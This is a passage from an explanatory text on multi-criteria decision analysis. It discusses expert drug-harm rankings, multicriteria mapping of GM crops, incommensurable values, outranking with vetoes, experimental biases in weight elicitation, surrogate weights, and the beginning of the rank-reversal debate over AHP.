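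*The Australian drug harms ranking study* (Bonomo, Norman and colleagues, 2019) had 25 experts score 22 drugs on the same 16 criteria, and alcohol again ranked as the most harmful. *US drug policy does not align with experts' rankings of drug harms* (Broman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the most recent panel, which met in Ohio in July 2024. Its 17 members used 18 criteria. Fentanyl ranked first with a score of 90, followed by methamphetamine, crack and heroin, and alcohol was fifth with 73. The scores correlated at 0.87 with the British scores and at 0.72 to 0.89 with those of the other panels. Broman and colleagues took these correlations as evidence that the findings are valid.

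The panels were not independent of each other. Dubljević (2018) found in *Toward an Improved Multi-Criteria Drug Harm Assessment Process* that most follow-up studies had reused the British criteria with small changes. Nutt was an author of the Australian study, and Phillips ran the American meeting. *Assessment of drug harm by final-year medical students and ChatGPT* noted that one senior author had taken part in all five earlier rankings it reviewed, and that this probably helped make them consistent.

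Some participants at the American meeting suggested treating the number of users and the harm to each user as separate criteria, which was close to the critics' main point. Phillips explained that experts in earlier studies had counted both as part of harm, and the panel followed that precedent. In the British study, however, the criteria for users had measured harm to the individual. The American scores for those criteria therefore measure something different, which makes a high correlation between the two studies' totals harder to interpret than it looks.

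A high correlation can also hide the disagreement that matters most to a legislator. Alcohol fell from first place in Britain to fifth in the United States, yet the correlation between the two countries' results was still 0.87. A Dutch panel that used five criteria and no weights put crack first, but its scores for harm to the population had a correlation of 0.84 with the British totals. Nutt and colleagues explained that social harms made up only a quarter of the Dutch score, while nearly half of the British criteria were social, which pushed alcohol up the British ranking. Panels with quite different weights can agree that heroin is worse than magic mushrooms because heroin is worse on nearly everything, so their agreement is little evidence that any of them had the right weights.

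Better evidence would come from people with different backgrounds. In *Ranking the Harm of Psychoactive Drugs Including Prescription Analgesics* (2020), German addiction specialists also put alcohol among the most harmful drugs, which gives the British result some support. *Differences between users' and addiction medicine experts' harm and benefit assessments* (2022) reported that most expert studies put alcohol first, but users placed it somewhat below the traditional illegal drugs, both in that study and in an earlier survey. More than half of the users in the 2022 study were patients seeking detoxification from opiates, so they do not represent users in general.

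### What British guidance asks of those who set weights

Phillips and his co-authors had raised the problem of whose preferences should count in the government's manual. They called the choice "ultimately political", and suggested that weights should often reflect the informed preferences of people as a whole. If a group could not agree, they advised carrying two or more sets of weights through the analysis, since people may agree on an option without agreeing on the weights. (Researchers studying genetically modified crops went further and kept every participant's results separate.)

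The government has since replaced that manual with *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, last updated in May 2024, which tells officials to seek consensus on weights in a decision conference. If a disagreement remains, they must record it and test whether it changes the ranking. *The Green Book* (2026), updated in February, permits MCDA for complex technical tradeoffs when officials are cutting a long list of options to a short one. It says they should use swing weighting with an expert facilitator, and recommends against simple scoring and weighting. Officials must then compare the shortlisted options using cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis.

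The drug panel was outside government and did not have to follow any of these rules. It would meet most of the technical ones, since it used swing weighting and a facilitator, but it would fit less well with the advice that the Government Analysis Function published in 2024. Under that advice, subject experts advise on how well each option performs and should not express preferences in that role, while "decision stakeholders" supply the preferences. One person may hold both roles, but the roles are separate. In the 2010 study the same people did both jobs on the same day, whereas the 1986 nuclear study had at least tried to keep specialists and managers apart.

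Under that division of labour, the panel's knowledge of toxicology and addiction would qualify it to score the drugs, but people with some standing to make the tradeoff would have to set the weights. Broman and colleagues came close to this view when they discussed the limits of their study. They wrote that "data cannot provide weights" and proposed a public consultation in which politicians, police officers, people who use drugs and others would each give their own weights.

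## Appraising genetically modified crops without merging people's weights

In 1998 and 1999, Andy Stirling of the University of Sussex and Sue Mayer of GeneWatch UK, a group concerned about genetic modification, interviewed twelve people from all sides of the British dispute over genetically modified (GM) crops. They kept each participant's weights separate, and *Rethinking risk* (Stirling and Mayer 1999) presents the resulting rankings side by side without averaging them. The British drug panel, more than a decade later, agreed on one set of weights in a day. The food company Unilever paid for the GM study, in consultation with Green Alliance and other environmental and consumer groups.

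Stirling and Mayer's method, multicriteria mapping, uses the scores and weights of ordinary multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) to find out how much a ranking depends on who makes it.

### Twelve interviews about one crop

The participants came from GM firms, government bodies, scientific advisory committees, universities and environmental organisations. Each compared the same six ways of growing oilseed rape: organic farming, integrated pest management, conventional intensive farming, and a GM crop under three different regulatory regimes. Participants could also add their own options, and together they added 18.

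Each of the twelve participants then chose their own criteria, 117 in all, or about ten each. Stirling and Mayer (2001), in *A Novel Approach to the Appraisal of Technological Risk*, argued that official procedures neglect many possible kinds of impact, and the lists support this. British regulation at the time did not cover any participant's full list, even for those from government and industry.

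The interviewer asked the participant to score each option twice under each criterion, once on pessimistic assumptions and once on optimistic ones, and to give reasons for both scores. The participant then weighted the criteria, looked at the resulting ranking and could change anything that seemed wrong.

Coburn, Stirling and Bone (2025), in *Multicriteria Mapping Manual*, give the arithmetic that the method uses today. The software rescales each criterion from 0, for the lowest score a participant gave any option, to 1 for the highest. It then applies the additive value model twice, once to the pessimistic scores and once to the optimistic ones. An imaginary participant with two criteria might produce the following:

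| Criterion | Weight | Organic farming | GM crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | 0.6 | 0.75 to 1.00 | 0 to 0.75 |
| Yield | 0.4 | 0 to 0.375 | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.45 to 0.75 | 0.20 to 0.85 |

This person ranks organic farming first under pessimistic assumptions and the GM crop first under optimistic ones, which a single score for each option would not have shown.

The table also suggests why averaging across people is a bad idea. Another participant might leave out yield and judge the crops on consumer choice and farm incomes. That person's 0 and 1 would mark a different worst and best, so totals of 0.6 from the two interviews would not be equivalent.

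Participants could also refuse to make tradeoffs. In the current method, a participant can declare a principle that rules out an option however well it scores elsewhere. Coburn and colleagues defend this by comparing it to a dictionary, where every word beginning with A comes before every word beginning with B, no matter which letters follow.

The manual is less convincing on weights. It correctly ties them to ranges, but its suggested explanation for interviewees starts with whether cost is more important than public health, the kind of question Morton calls ill-formed. The interviewer mentions the ranges only briefly after that, so some participants may give weights that reflect general importance.

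### Where the rankings differed

Stirling and Mayer's published chart shows the rankings of ten participants, grouped as academic scientists, government advisers, public interest groups and industry. Organic farming ranked above the GM options on environmental criteria across a wide range of views. It also tended to rank highest overall, although participants disagreed more about that. Only the government advisers preferred voluntary controls on GM crops, the government's policy at the time, to statutory ones.

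The optimistic and pessimistic scores showed some overlap between people on opposing sides. One participant from the biotechnology industry scored organic farming level with any GM option. One opponent of GM crops conceded that some GM strategies at their best might do as well as some of the alternatives at their worst.

The finding that organic farming tended to do best should be interpreted cautiously, because it informally merges the participants' rankings. It amounts to counting how many participants put an option near the top, and that count depends on whom the researchers invited. Twelve specialists chosen to cover the range of opinion can show how wide that range is, but not how many people hold each view.

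Participants disagreed partly about weights, but mainly about which issues to include, how to frame them and how to judge an option's performance. Averaging the weights would therefore have left most of the dispute unresolved. A Pareto front computed from one agreed list of objectives would have had the same problem, since it allows for disagreement only about tradeoffs among the listed objectives.

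### The case for "plural and conditional" advice

In a 2010 article in Nature, Stirling argued that experts should stop giving governments a single definitive interpretation when knowledge is uncertain. He wanted their advice to be "plural", setting out several reasonable interpretations, and "conditional", stating the assumptions and values each depends on.

His main evidence was a comparison of 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Individual studies often reported their results with little or no uncertainty, but across the studies the estimates varied by many orders of magnitude and could support almost any ranking of the technologies. Two ministers who had each seen only one study, and not the same one, could make opposite decisions and both sincerely call them science-based.

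Stirling also appealed to rational choice theory, which shows that analysis cannot guarantee a unique answer when people disagree about how to frame a problem. The best-known result is Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The theorem is a good reason to distrust anyone who presents a merged ranking as the only rational one. It does not show that merging is pointless, since parliaments still vote even though every voting rule has some flaw.

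Official guidance from the Government Analysis Function describes MCDA as a prescriptive method, which indicates what a decision maker should do to be consistent with preferences they have already stated. Multicriteria mapping is more useful earlier, before anyone has settled whose preferences the decision should follow.

### A ministry still has to decide

Several civil servants told Stirling that results in this form would be "absolutely no use" in making policy. But when he presented them to Mo Mowlam, the cabinet minister responsible, she was very positive. Her reaction suggests a politician can understand and value conflicting rankings, but it doesn't show how she would have used them to decide.

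The civil servants had a point, because a ministry must either license a crop or refuse it, and twelve separate rankings do not determine which it should do. Somebody will merge them without having to state any weights, perhaps an official drafting a recommendation or a minister who picks the ranking closest to her own opinion. In 1986 the US Energy Secretary could defend his choice of nuclear waste sites by citing the partial rankings that supported it, and a minister with a dozen complete rankings would have even more to choose from.

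Stirling answered that single verdicts are more open to political manipulation, because plural advice makes the pressure easier to see. He pointed to the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, whose reports set out members' differing recommendations and their reasons. But the committee also sets the interest rate by majority vote, and the Bank publishes how each member voted. The precedent therefore supports combining separate opinions with a public rule for reaching a decision.

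A ministry could similarly publish the separate rankings, then say which participants' assumptions it accepted and what weights it applied. The map would show how many reasonable people would have decided otherwise, and the ministry would still have to defend its own tradeoffs.

Replacing the specialists with members of the public would not remove the problem. Stirling argues in *Analysis, participation and power* (2006) that quantitative analysis and public deliberation are both vulnerable to pressure to justify decisions. Researchers have nevertheless used the method with citizens. The University of Sussex's *Multicriteria Mapping*, an online collection of case studies, describes four panels of twelve residents in the London borough of Camden, who spent several weeks appraising ways to deal with the shortage of donor kidneys. Some policies came out clearly ahead despite wide disagreement,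 and in such a case a ministry can act without settling whose weights are right.

The software can now also average results across participants. Coburn and colleagues warn that these averages can exaggerate agreement and recommend particular caution with any overall "bottom line".

### Whether some values cannot be ranked

The case for keeping rankings apart would be stronger if some options could not be ranked against each other at all, even by one person. Joseph Raz defended this possibility in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He called two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good either. (Chang, as noted earlier, calls this incomparability.)

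The usual argument that one option can be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another relies on a small improvement to one of them. Suppose someone is choosing between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two were equal, adding £500 a year to the lawyer's salary would make law the better choice. Yet many people would find the choice just as hard after the pay rise. So the careers were not equal, and since neither was better, none of the three relations held between them.

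One objection is that the person doesn't know enough about the two lives to see which is better. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Chang answered with cases such as comparing the taste of a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, where there is little the drinker could fail to know. Another objection, which John Broome has developed, is that "better than" is vague, like "bald", and these cases are borderline.

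Chang accepts the small-improvement argument but denies that such options are incomparable. She proposes a fourth relation, in which two items are "on a par". Her argument starts with an imaginary, very bad sculptor, who is clearly less creative than Mozart. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, ending with Michelangelo. It seems odd that one slight improvement could make a sculptor incomparable with Mozart. If none can, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, even though neither is better and they are not exactly equal. The argument's weak point is that it relies on small steps, and similar reasoning appears to prove that removing grains one at a time never destroys a heap of sand.

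Raz had another reason for doubting that every value has a price. Many people would be indignant if someone offered them money to leave their spouse for a month. On his account, part of valuing companionship is refusing to treat it as something money can buy. A decision analyst might point out that the same people take jobs that keep them away from home. Raz could reply that they can take such a job without putting a price on the marriage. Some participants who rule out a GM crop on principle may feel the same way about nature.

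### What a choice reveals about a tradeoff

Decision analysts reply that people must choose, and that a choice reveals a tradeoff whether or not anyone states one. The bus corridor seems to support this, since a mayor who pays an extra $3 million for the six minutes the busway saves apparently values a minute at $500,000 or more.

But that choice sets only a lower limit, and the mayor may have no exact rate in mind. Suppose the mayor considers anything from $300,000 to $600,000 a minute reasonable. The bus lanes are better at the bottom of this range and the busway is better at the top. If the busway becomes $300,000 cheaper, its extra minutes cost $450,000 each, which is still inside the range, so either option could still be better. The busway would be better at every reasonable rate only if its extra cost fell below $1.8 million.

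This is the small-improvement argument with a range of rates instead of a single rate. Whether the cause is incomparability, parity, vagueness or ignorance, a single weight would be more precise than the mayor's beliefs. A range can still rule out some options on a front.

Choices may also be inconsistent with any single rate. Suppose the mayor approves the busway at $500,000 a minute and a year later refuses the same six-minute saving on an otherwise identical street for $2.7 million. The first choice implies a value of at least $500,000 a minute, and the second implies at most $450,000. The mayor's values need not have changed in any other way, because both decisions were within the range that seemed reasonable.

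The city has nevertheless paid $3 million for a saving it could have bought for $2.7 million, which is a good reason to fix one rate and use it in both places. The analyst's answer is therefore more useful as advice about future choices than as a description of what past choices revealed.

### Outranking and the veto

Another response is to keep comparing options but limit how far a gain on one objective can make up for a loss on another. Bernard Roy, a French operations researcher, introduced one such method, ELECTRE, in 1968. The approach is called outranking because it compares options in pairs, and one option outranks another when there is enough support for saying it is at least as good and no overwhelming objection to saying so.

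Suppose the city adds a third objective to its bus corridor, which is to keep road access for shops.

| Objective | Weight | Separate busway | Painted bus lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trip (minutes) | 0.60 | 40 | 46 |
| Cost ($ million) | 0.25 | 7 | 4 |
| Shops that lose road access | 0.15 | 30 | 2 |

Under the city's rules, one option outranks another if it does at least as well on objectives with a combined weight of at least 0.55 and cuts off at most 20 more shops than the other. This limit of 20 is the veto threshold.

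The busway is better only on time, but time has a weight of 0.60, so the busway passes the support test. It then fails the veto test because it would cut off 28 more shops than the bus lanes would. The criteria supporting the bus lanes have a combined weight of only 0.40, so the bus lanes don't outrank the busway either, and the method leaves the two options unranked.

An additive value model would always give an answer. At the city's earlier rate of $750,000 a minute, the busway's time saving is worth $1.5 million more than its extra cost, so the model would favor the busway if the city valued each shop's access at less than about $53,000. Even if the city valued access more highly, a fast enough busway could make up for lost access to any number of shops, whereas under the veto no time saving would be enough.

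The weights here work like votes, so the busway gets the full 0.60 whether it is six minutes faster or one. Later versions of ELECTRE can count small differences less than fully. An importance weight with no range attached has a definite meaning in this kind of vote, though not in an additive model.

Giuseppe Munda, who wrote on weak comparability with Martinez-Alier and O'Neill, set out a method he calls social multi-criteria evaluation in 2004. It limits how far gains on one criterion can offset losses on another. He argued that if gains can fully offset losses, a good economic result can hide severe environmental damage. The method has two separate analyses. In the first, analysts compare the options on the criteria, using weights that express importance. They derive these weights from stated ethical positions and then vary them. In the second, they record how each social group judges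 each option and look for coalitions that might support or block it. A minister can then see when a high-ranking option is unacceptable to the people who would live beside it.

Outranking still requires a value judgement. If the city raised the veto threshold from 20 shops to 30, the busway would outrank the bus lanes, so whoever sets the threshold decides the result. A sharp threshold is also hard to defend as a description of what people value, because it implies that a large time saving can outweigh the loss of 20 shops but no saving, however large, can outweigh the loss of 21. It makes more sense as a safeguard against harms that are irreversible or fall on a few people, when the city doesn't trust its own exchange rates.

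A policy optimizer also raises a practical difficulty, because a million candidates form about 500 billion pairs, and many of those comparisons may end without a ranking. A simpler approach is to turn the veto into a fixed limit, discard every policy that cuts off more than 20 shops, and search among the rest. Shopkeepers could easily understand such a limit and argue about it. But among the remaining policies, the search would not favor those that cut off fewer shops unless the city also kept shop access as an objective.

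## Experiments on how people set weights

Swing weighting, the tradeoff method and veto thresholds all depend on people giving sensible answers to unfamiliar questions. Researchers have tested such answers since the 1970s. They can check whether a person's weights are consistent with each other, though not whether they match the person's real values, which nobody can observe. If the range of one objective doubles and every unit of it stays equally valuable, its weight relative to the others should double too. An experimenter can ask for weights, change a range and ask again. Most people change their weights too little, an error known as range insensitivity.

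### Changing a range and asking again

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, asked 24 psychology students in California to evaluate five apartments and five sites for a natural gas plant, each described on six attributes. After the students had set their weights, the experimenters changed the range of one attribute, such as the number of break-ins a year, and asked for the weights again. The instructions told the students to take ranges into account. Four could not follow the method. The other 20 made 40 revisions, and only one was correct. The weight moved in the right direction in 19, which is little better than guessing. But the required changes were small, so ordinary inconsistency could explain some of the errors.

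A second experiment used a much simpler problem. Three cars differed only in gas mileage and heaviness, and the starting weights favored mileage over heaviness 2:1. The experimenters then doubled every car's mileage, which doubled the gap between the highest and lowest mileage, so the ratio should have risen to 4:1. They asked 34 students whether the weights should change. Twenty-four said no, and five gave the right answer. They told another group that the weights should change, and 14 of its members moved them in the wrong direction, while seven moved them in the right one.

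The 4:1 answer assumes that every extra mile per gallon is equally valuable, but a driver paying for fuel might disagree. Over 100 miles, going from 10 to 30 miles per gallon saves 6.7 gallons, while going from 20 to 60 saves only 3.3. Some of the students who lowered the weight on mileage may have been thinking about fuel use.

Later researchers measured how far people fell short. The range sensitivity index, which von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, introduced, converts each weight w to odds, w ÷ (1 − w), and compares two changes:

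index = actual change in odds ÷ required change in odds

An index of 1 means that someone adjusted fully, and 0 means that they did not adjust. The experiment compared asking people directly for ratios of importance with using regression to infer weights from their judgements of whole options. People adjusted too little under both methods, although the regression method did better. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) reviewed this research and reported results between 0.17 and 0.75, with an average of 0.34, which means that people made about a third of the change they should have made.

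The wording of the question makes a large difference. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three question formats in two experiments. According to Monat, the index was 0.12 for direct ratings of importance, 0.62 for swing weighting and 0.63 to 0.78 for tradeoff questions. Fischer's explanation was that people notice ranges more when a question makes them compare an improvement on one objective with an improvement on another.

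In the bus corridor case, the cost range halved when the council dropped road widening, so the weight on cost had to fall from 0.40 to 0.25 to keep the value of a minute at $750,000. The table shows what would happen if council members adjusted their weights only as much as the people in these experiments did.

| Adjustment | Index | Weight on cost | Implied value of a minute | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
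| None | 0 | 0.40 | $375,000 | Bus lanes |
| Direct rating | 0.12 | 0.39 | $399,000 | Bus lanes |
| Average of the 1993 results | 0.34 | 0.36 | $452,000 | Bus lanes |
| Swing weighting | 0.62 | 0.32 | $543,000 | Busway |
| Tradeoff questions, best result | 0.78 | 0.29 | $615,000 | Busway |
| Full | 1 | 0.25 | $750,000 | Busway |

The busway's extra minutes cost $500,000 each, so any index above 0.5 leads to the right choice here. Swing weighting would have led to that choice, but direct rating would not have.

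People seldom ignore ranges completely. *Range and Number-of-Levels Effects in Derived and Stated Measures of Attribute Importance* reports that changing the range affected all five measures of importance it compared, including people's own ratings. But people seem to think of importance as a lasting attitude. Monat suggests that lowering the weight on safety because the options are about equally safe feels like admitting to bad values. He reviews six experiments by Beattie and Baron, in which ranges affected weights only once. That experiment used invented scales for leadership and interpersonal skills, which participants could not relate to anything they knew. When objectives are familiar, people may use ranges they remember from life instead of the ones in front of them.

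### Fixing the scale in advance

Because people may not adjust their weights when the range changes, Monat proposes keeping the range fixed. Each person names a level they would call excellent and one they would call terrible, whether or not any option reaches them. These levels become the ends of a global scale, and the person then rates importance as usual.

One of Monat's examples shows the problem this is meant to solve. A car buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and gives mileage, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars on the shortlist cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The most expensive, an Accord, is best on everything else, and the cheapest, a Cavalier, is better than the others only on price. If each scale runs from the worst of these cars to the best and the weights don't change, the $200 price difference is enough for the Cavalier to beat the Accord by 7.0 to 3.0. If the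 buyer's 0.7 referred to an $8,000 range of prices, the weight on price should have fallen to about 0.18. An index of 0.62, the typical result for swing weighting, was good enough for the bus corridor, but here it lowers the weight only to 0.51, and the Cavalier still wins, 5.07 to 4.94.

Monat then tested the remedy on 42 graduate students and staff, using three similar cars priced within 1 percent of each other. With global scales and importance weights, everyone's scores ranked the Accord first, the Saturn second and the Cavalier third. With swing weights on local scales, 41 of the 42 still put the Accord first, but six put the Cavalier above the Saturn. An experiment with televisions gave a similar result, and one with electric guitars found little difference between the methods.

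Monat counts a preference for the Cavalier over the Saturn as an error. But the Saturn cost $100 more for one more mile per gallon and one more point for style, so a buyer who preferred to keep the $100 had made no obvious mistake. The weights provide better evidence. People whose two sets of scores disagreed had given the $200 price difference a median swing weight of 0.33, compared with 0.11 for everyone else. Monat had also designed the experiments around cases where local scales were likely to fail.

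Weights still have to be connected with ranges when the scale is global. In the car experiment, the price people called terrible varied from $22,000 to $60,000. Suppose two buyers both call $18,000 excellent and give price the same weight, but one calls $31,000 terrible and the other $60,000. A dollar then counts for less than a third as much for the second buyer, who may not have intended that. Monat speculates that people already have suitable ranges in mind when they rate importance, but says this still needs testing. The evidence so far is discouraging, since von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an "intuitive range" were no better than others. Monat replies that they had not asked people for the extremes of a global scale.

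Fixed scales are still worth having in a policy optimizer because they keep its exchange rates from drifting. People should then give swing weights for those fixed ranges. A swing weight measures what the fixed range is worth, so using the two together does not correct for range twice, which is Monat's concern about the combination.

### Splitting, spreading and the choice of method

Other errors arise even when every range stays the same. Suppose the city replaces trip time with two objectives, waiting at the stop and riding the bus. Together, the two should get the weight that trip time had, but people usually give them more, an error called the splitting bias. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, reviewed five experiments on this bias, and all five found it. It has appeared even when experimenters told people to avoid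 it. Whoever writes the list of objectives can therefore raise the weight of a concern by dividing it into several objectives. For example, the British drug panel had two criteria for death, which may have given death more weight than a single criterion would have.

Analysts often group objectives under headings, ask people to weight the headings and then ask them to divide each heading's weight among its objectives. This can cause the opposite error, which Marttunen and colleagues call the asymmetry bias, where adding objectives to a heading makes each one count for less. Suppose one heading covers two objectives and another covers five, and all seven matter equally. The larger heading should get 2.5 times the weight of the smaller. If people weight the headings equally, each objective in the smaller group gets 0.25 and each one in the larger group gets 0.10.

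The equalizing bias is a tendency to spread weights too evenly, perhaps because people start from equal shares and adjust too little. Most of the evidence comes from people dividing money or probabilities, so the bias may not apply to weights. Averages across a large group tend towards equal weights, but that can happen even when nobody chose equal weights. If one person chooses 0.8 and 0.2 and another chooses 0.2 and 0.8, both weights average 0.5.

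The same person can give the same objectives different weights depending on the method. Fischer found that people gave the most important objective more weight when they answered tradeoff questions than when they used swing weighting or direct rating, although a later comparison cited by Marttunen and colleagues found no such difference. The analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare objectives two at a time, usually on a scale from 1 to 9, tends to produce more uneven weights than these three methods. On that scale, none of ten objectives can get a weight above 0.50, however much someone cares about it.

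Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, showed that results can vary even within the tradeoff method. They asked 336 people to choose an apartment on three attributes. One attribute serves as the reference for all the comparisons, and the person improves an attribute from its worst level until two imaginary apartments seem equally good. People who start at the worst level may stop too soon. Suppose someone's weights should be 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, but they always stop at 80 percent of the right improvement. The method gives 0.56, 0.27 and 0.18 if the most important attribute is the reference, and 0.52, 0.31 and 0.17 if the least important is, so the middle attribute loses or gains weight depending on which reference the analyst chose. Sun and colleagues found a significant effect of this kind, which shrank when they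 used both references and reconciled the answers.

### Sixty-one real cases

Most of these experiments used students, who had no stake in the result. Marttunen and colleagues looked for the same errors in 230 sets of weights from 61 published environmental and energy studies across 25 countries. Some sets came from one person and others were group averages.

They found good support for the asymmetry bias. In 71 percent of 103 sets, objectives in the smallest group had a higher average weight than objectives in the largest. In 20 sets, the top objective belonged to a group that did not have the highest weight, and in 17 of those, that group was the smallest. The bias would produce this pattern, but some of it could be genuine, because a concern that people care about a great deal might need only one or two measures.

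The weights did not show the equalizing bias. Across 96 sets of weights, the lowest weight on a main objective averaged 0.15 and the highest averaged 0.43, and only about 5 percent of the sets were close to equal.

Environmental objectives received an average weight of 0.38 and economic ones 0.22. People may consider it more respectable to put nature before money, and analysts may have shown them the wrong ranges. But few participants would have had to pay for the projects, and the studies often recruited people worried about the environment. A low weight on cost can also be correct if the options cost about the same.

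The published studies could not show whether people neglected ranges or split objectives, because that requires asking about the same decision in two versions. Two of the cases do suggest neglect of ranges. In one, a low weight on economic objectives put the most expensive option first, to the surprise of two stakeholders. In the other, about wind farms, a stakeholder gave one point of public acceptance on a ten-point scale seven times the weight of a €117 million difference in investment costs. Either person could have spotted the problem if someone had converted their weights into an exchange rate and read it back to them. (The weights in the US lung allocation score, a deployed system, had a similar problem with ranges.)

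The researchers chose their cases deliberately, and one case could contribute as many as 25 sets of weights, so the percentages do not describe MCDA in general. They do suggest that the errors seen in the laboratory are not limited to unmotivated students.

### Asking better questions

Marttunen and colleagues recommend training people, asking the same thing in more than one way, and simplifying any list with more than about 15 objectives. In each of their ten cases with more than 20 objectives, over two-thirds had weights of 0.05 or less. In three cases with long lists, the five to eight least important objectives together weighed as much as the most important one.

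Stating the ranges, the most obvious improvement, is not enough by itself, as the students in 1978 showed. Training may also have limits. Sun and colleagues report that warning people about anchoring or encouraging them to think harder has often had limited effects, while changing the structure of the task has worked more consistently. This favours swing and tradeoff questions, which have people compare ranges as part of the task, over a lecture followed by direct rating.

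Consistency checks can catch remaining errors. In the 1986 nuclear waste study, Ralph Keeney asked the managers directly about a rate that their earlier tradeoffs already implied, and their answer matched it. The check would have been stronger if that rate had been harder to work out from their earlier answers.

Imperfect weights often do little harm when there are few options. In the apartment and gas plant experiment, the students' faulty revisions changed the best option in only three of 40 cases.

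### Asking only for a ranking

Another response is to ask for less. People often find it easier to rank objectives than to say how much more one matters than another, and a formula can turn the ranking into surrogate weights. The best-known formula is the rank-order centroid. With n objectives, the one in position i gets

wᵢ = (1/n) × (1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/n)

For three objectives the weights are:

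- First: (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) ÷ 3 = 0.611
- Second: (1/2 + 1/3) ÷ 3 = 0.278
- Third: (1/3) ÷ 3 = 0.111

The formula averages all the sets of weights that agree with the ranking, treating each as equally likely. Those sets form a triangle with corners at (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and their average is the triangle's centre, or centroid.

To test such formulas, researchers generate random "true" weights, keep only their order, calculate surrogate weights from that order and check whether both sets of weights lead to the same option. Danielson and Ekenberg (2016), in *A Robustness Study of State-of-the-Art Surrogate Weights for MCDM*, ran two million of these trials and showed how much the results depend on how the true weights are generated. One method simulates people dividing a fixed 100 points among the objectives at random. Another gives each objective a random score from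 0 to 100 and then rescales the scores, which produces more even weights.

With 12 objectives and 12 options, the centroid formula chose the right option 83.4 percent of the time under the first assumption and 73.4 percent under the second. The first assumption favours the formula because the average of the true weights in that test is exactly the centroid. A 2002 study used the second kind of distribution and found that the rank sum formula, which gives three objectives weights of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, did better. A simulation can't determine which assumption describes real people.

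Danielson and Ekenberg got better results by also asking whether each objective was slightly, clearly or much more important than the next. Their preferred formula using these answers had an average success rate of 86.9 percent across both assumptions, compared with 81.3 percent for the centroid. More options made the task harder. With three objectives under the first assumption, the centroid's success rate fell from 90.2 percent with three options to 79.1 percent with 15, and it may fall further with thousands. Danielson (2023), in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA*, concludes that no single approach is best in every setting.

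Surrogate weights are also insensitive to range, because they change only if a new range changes the ranking. In the bus corridor, the full swing in time is worth more than the full swing in cost whether or not road widening is on the list. The centroid formula therefore gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25 in both cases, and removing road widening cuts the implied value of a minute from $1.5 million to $750,000.

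A ranking can be useful without the formula. If one option scores higher than another at every corner of the triangle, it scores higher for all weights that agree with the ranking, so the decision maker doesn't need to assume which weights are likely. If it scores higher at some corners and lower at others, the decision maker has to give more information about the weights than the ranking.

### If the weights did not exist beforehand

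These tests assume that people have true weights that a good method would uncover. Danielson and Ekenberg accept that such weights may not exist. Many psychologists hold that people often construct preferences while answering questions about them, which would explain why people give different answers to equivalent questions. Few people have ever had to put a dollar value on a minute spent on the bus, so they are unlikely to have one ready.

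The experiments also provide some evidence that people have stable values. People resist changing their weights partly because they already have firm attitudes about what matters. But an attitude such as "safety comes first" doesn't specify an exchange rate, and people may make up that rate on the spot.

If so, range insensitivity is still an error. A council is inconsistent if the value it places on a minute halves without a reason when road widening is dropped from the list, whether or not anyone held either value beforehand. But when swing weighting and tradeoff questions disagree, nobody can say which is closer to the truth. Analysts can instead judge a method by whether people still accept its results after seeing their implications.

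*State-of-the-Art Prescriptive Criteria Weight Elicitation* (Riabacke, Danielson and Ekenberg, 2012) quotes a description of decision analysis that fits this view. The decision theorist Simon French saw its purpose as guiding people's perceptions towards a consistency they aspire to. The person asking the questions then helps to make the weights and can push them in a preferred direction. A public body should therefore publish its questions along with the weights, including which objective served as the reference and what ranges people saw.

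It should also ask the question in at least two ways and keep both answers. If direct rating gives the council $399,000 a minute and swing weighting gives $543,000, an optimizer using the average of $471,000 would select the bus lanes, and the disagreement between the two methods would be hidden. Running the optimizer at both rates would produce both schemes, and the council could then argue about whether six minutes are worth $3 million.

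## The dispute over rank reversal

When the city in the bus example dropped road widening from its list, the painted bus lanes overtook the busway, although neither scheme had changed. This is a rank reversal, a change in the order of two options caused by adding or removing a third. People can cause one by failing to adjust their weights when a range changes. A formula can also cause one by rescaling the scores automatically, so that the same weights imply different exchange rates.

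Decision analysts have argued about rank reversal since 1983, mainly in connection with the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), a popular method that US transplant officials later used in their work on lung allocation. Critics consider reversal a fault in AHP's arithmetic. Defenders reply that adding an option should sometimes change the order of the existing ones.

### How AHP produces a score

Thomas Saaty developed AHP at the Wharton School between 1971 and 1975. On its scale for comparing two criteria, 1 means equal importance, and 3, 5, 7 and 9 mean that one criterion is moderately, strongly, very strongly or extremely more important than the other. *The Analytic Hierarchy Process* (R. W. Saaty, 1987) gives the example of a teenager choosing a college, who judged ambience 7 times as important as location, twice as important as reputation and 3 times as important as academics.

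The answers go into a square table A. The entry aᵢⱼ is the number of times more important criterion i is than criterion j, and the opposite cell holds its reciprocal. If the answers were perfectly consistent, every entry would be a ratio of two weights, wᵢ ÷ wⱼ. The teenager's were not. He rated ambience at twice reputation, and reputation equal to academics, so ambience should have been twice academics instead of three times. To find weights that fit such answers as a whole, the software solves

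A w = λ w

for the largest possible λ. The solution w is called the principal eigenvector, and after rescaling to sum to 1 it gives the weights, or "priorities". Ambience got 0.49 and location 0.05.

With n criteria, λ equals n if the answers are consistent and exceeds n if they are not. The consistency check compares the excess with what random answers would produce:

consistency ratio = [(λ − n) ÷ (n − 1)] ÷ random average

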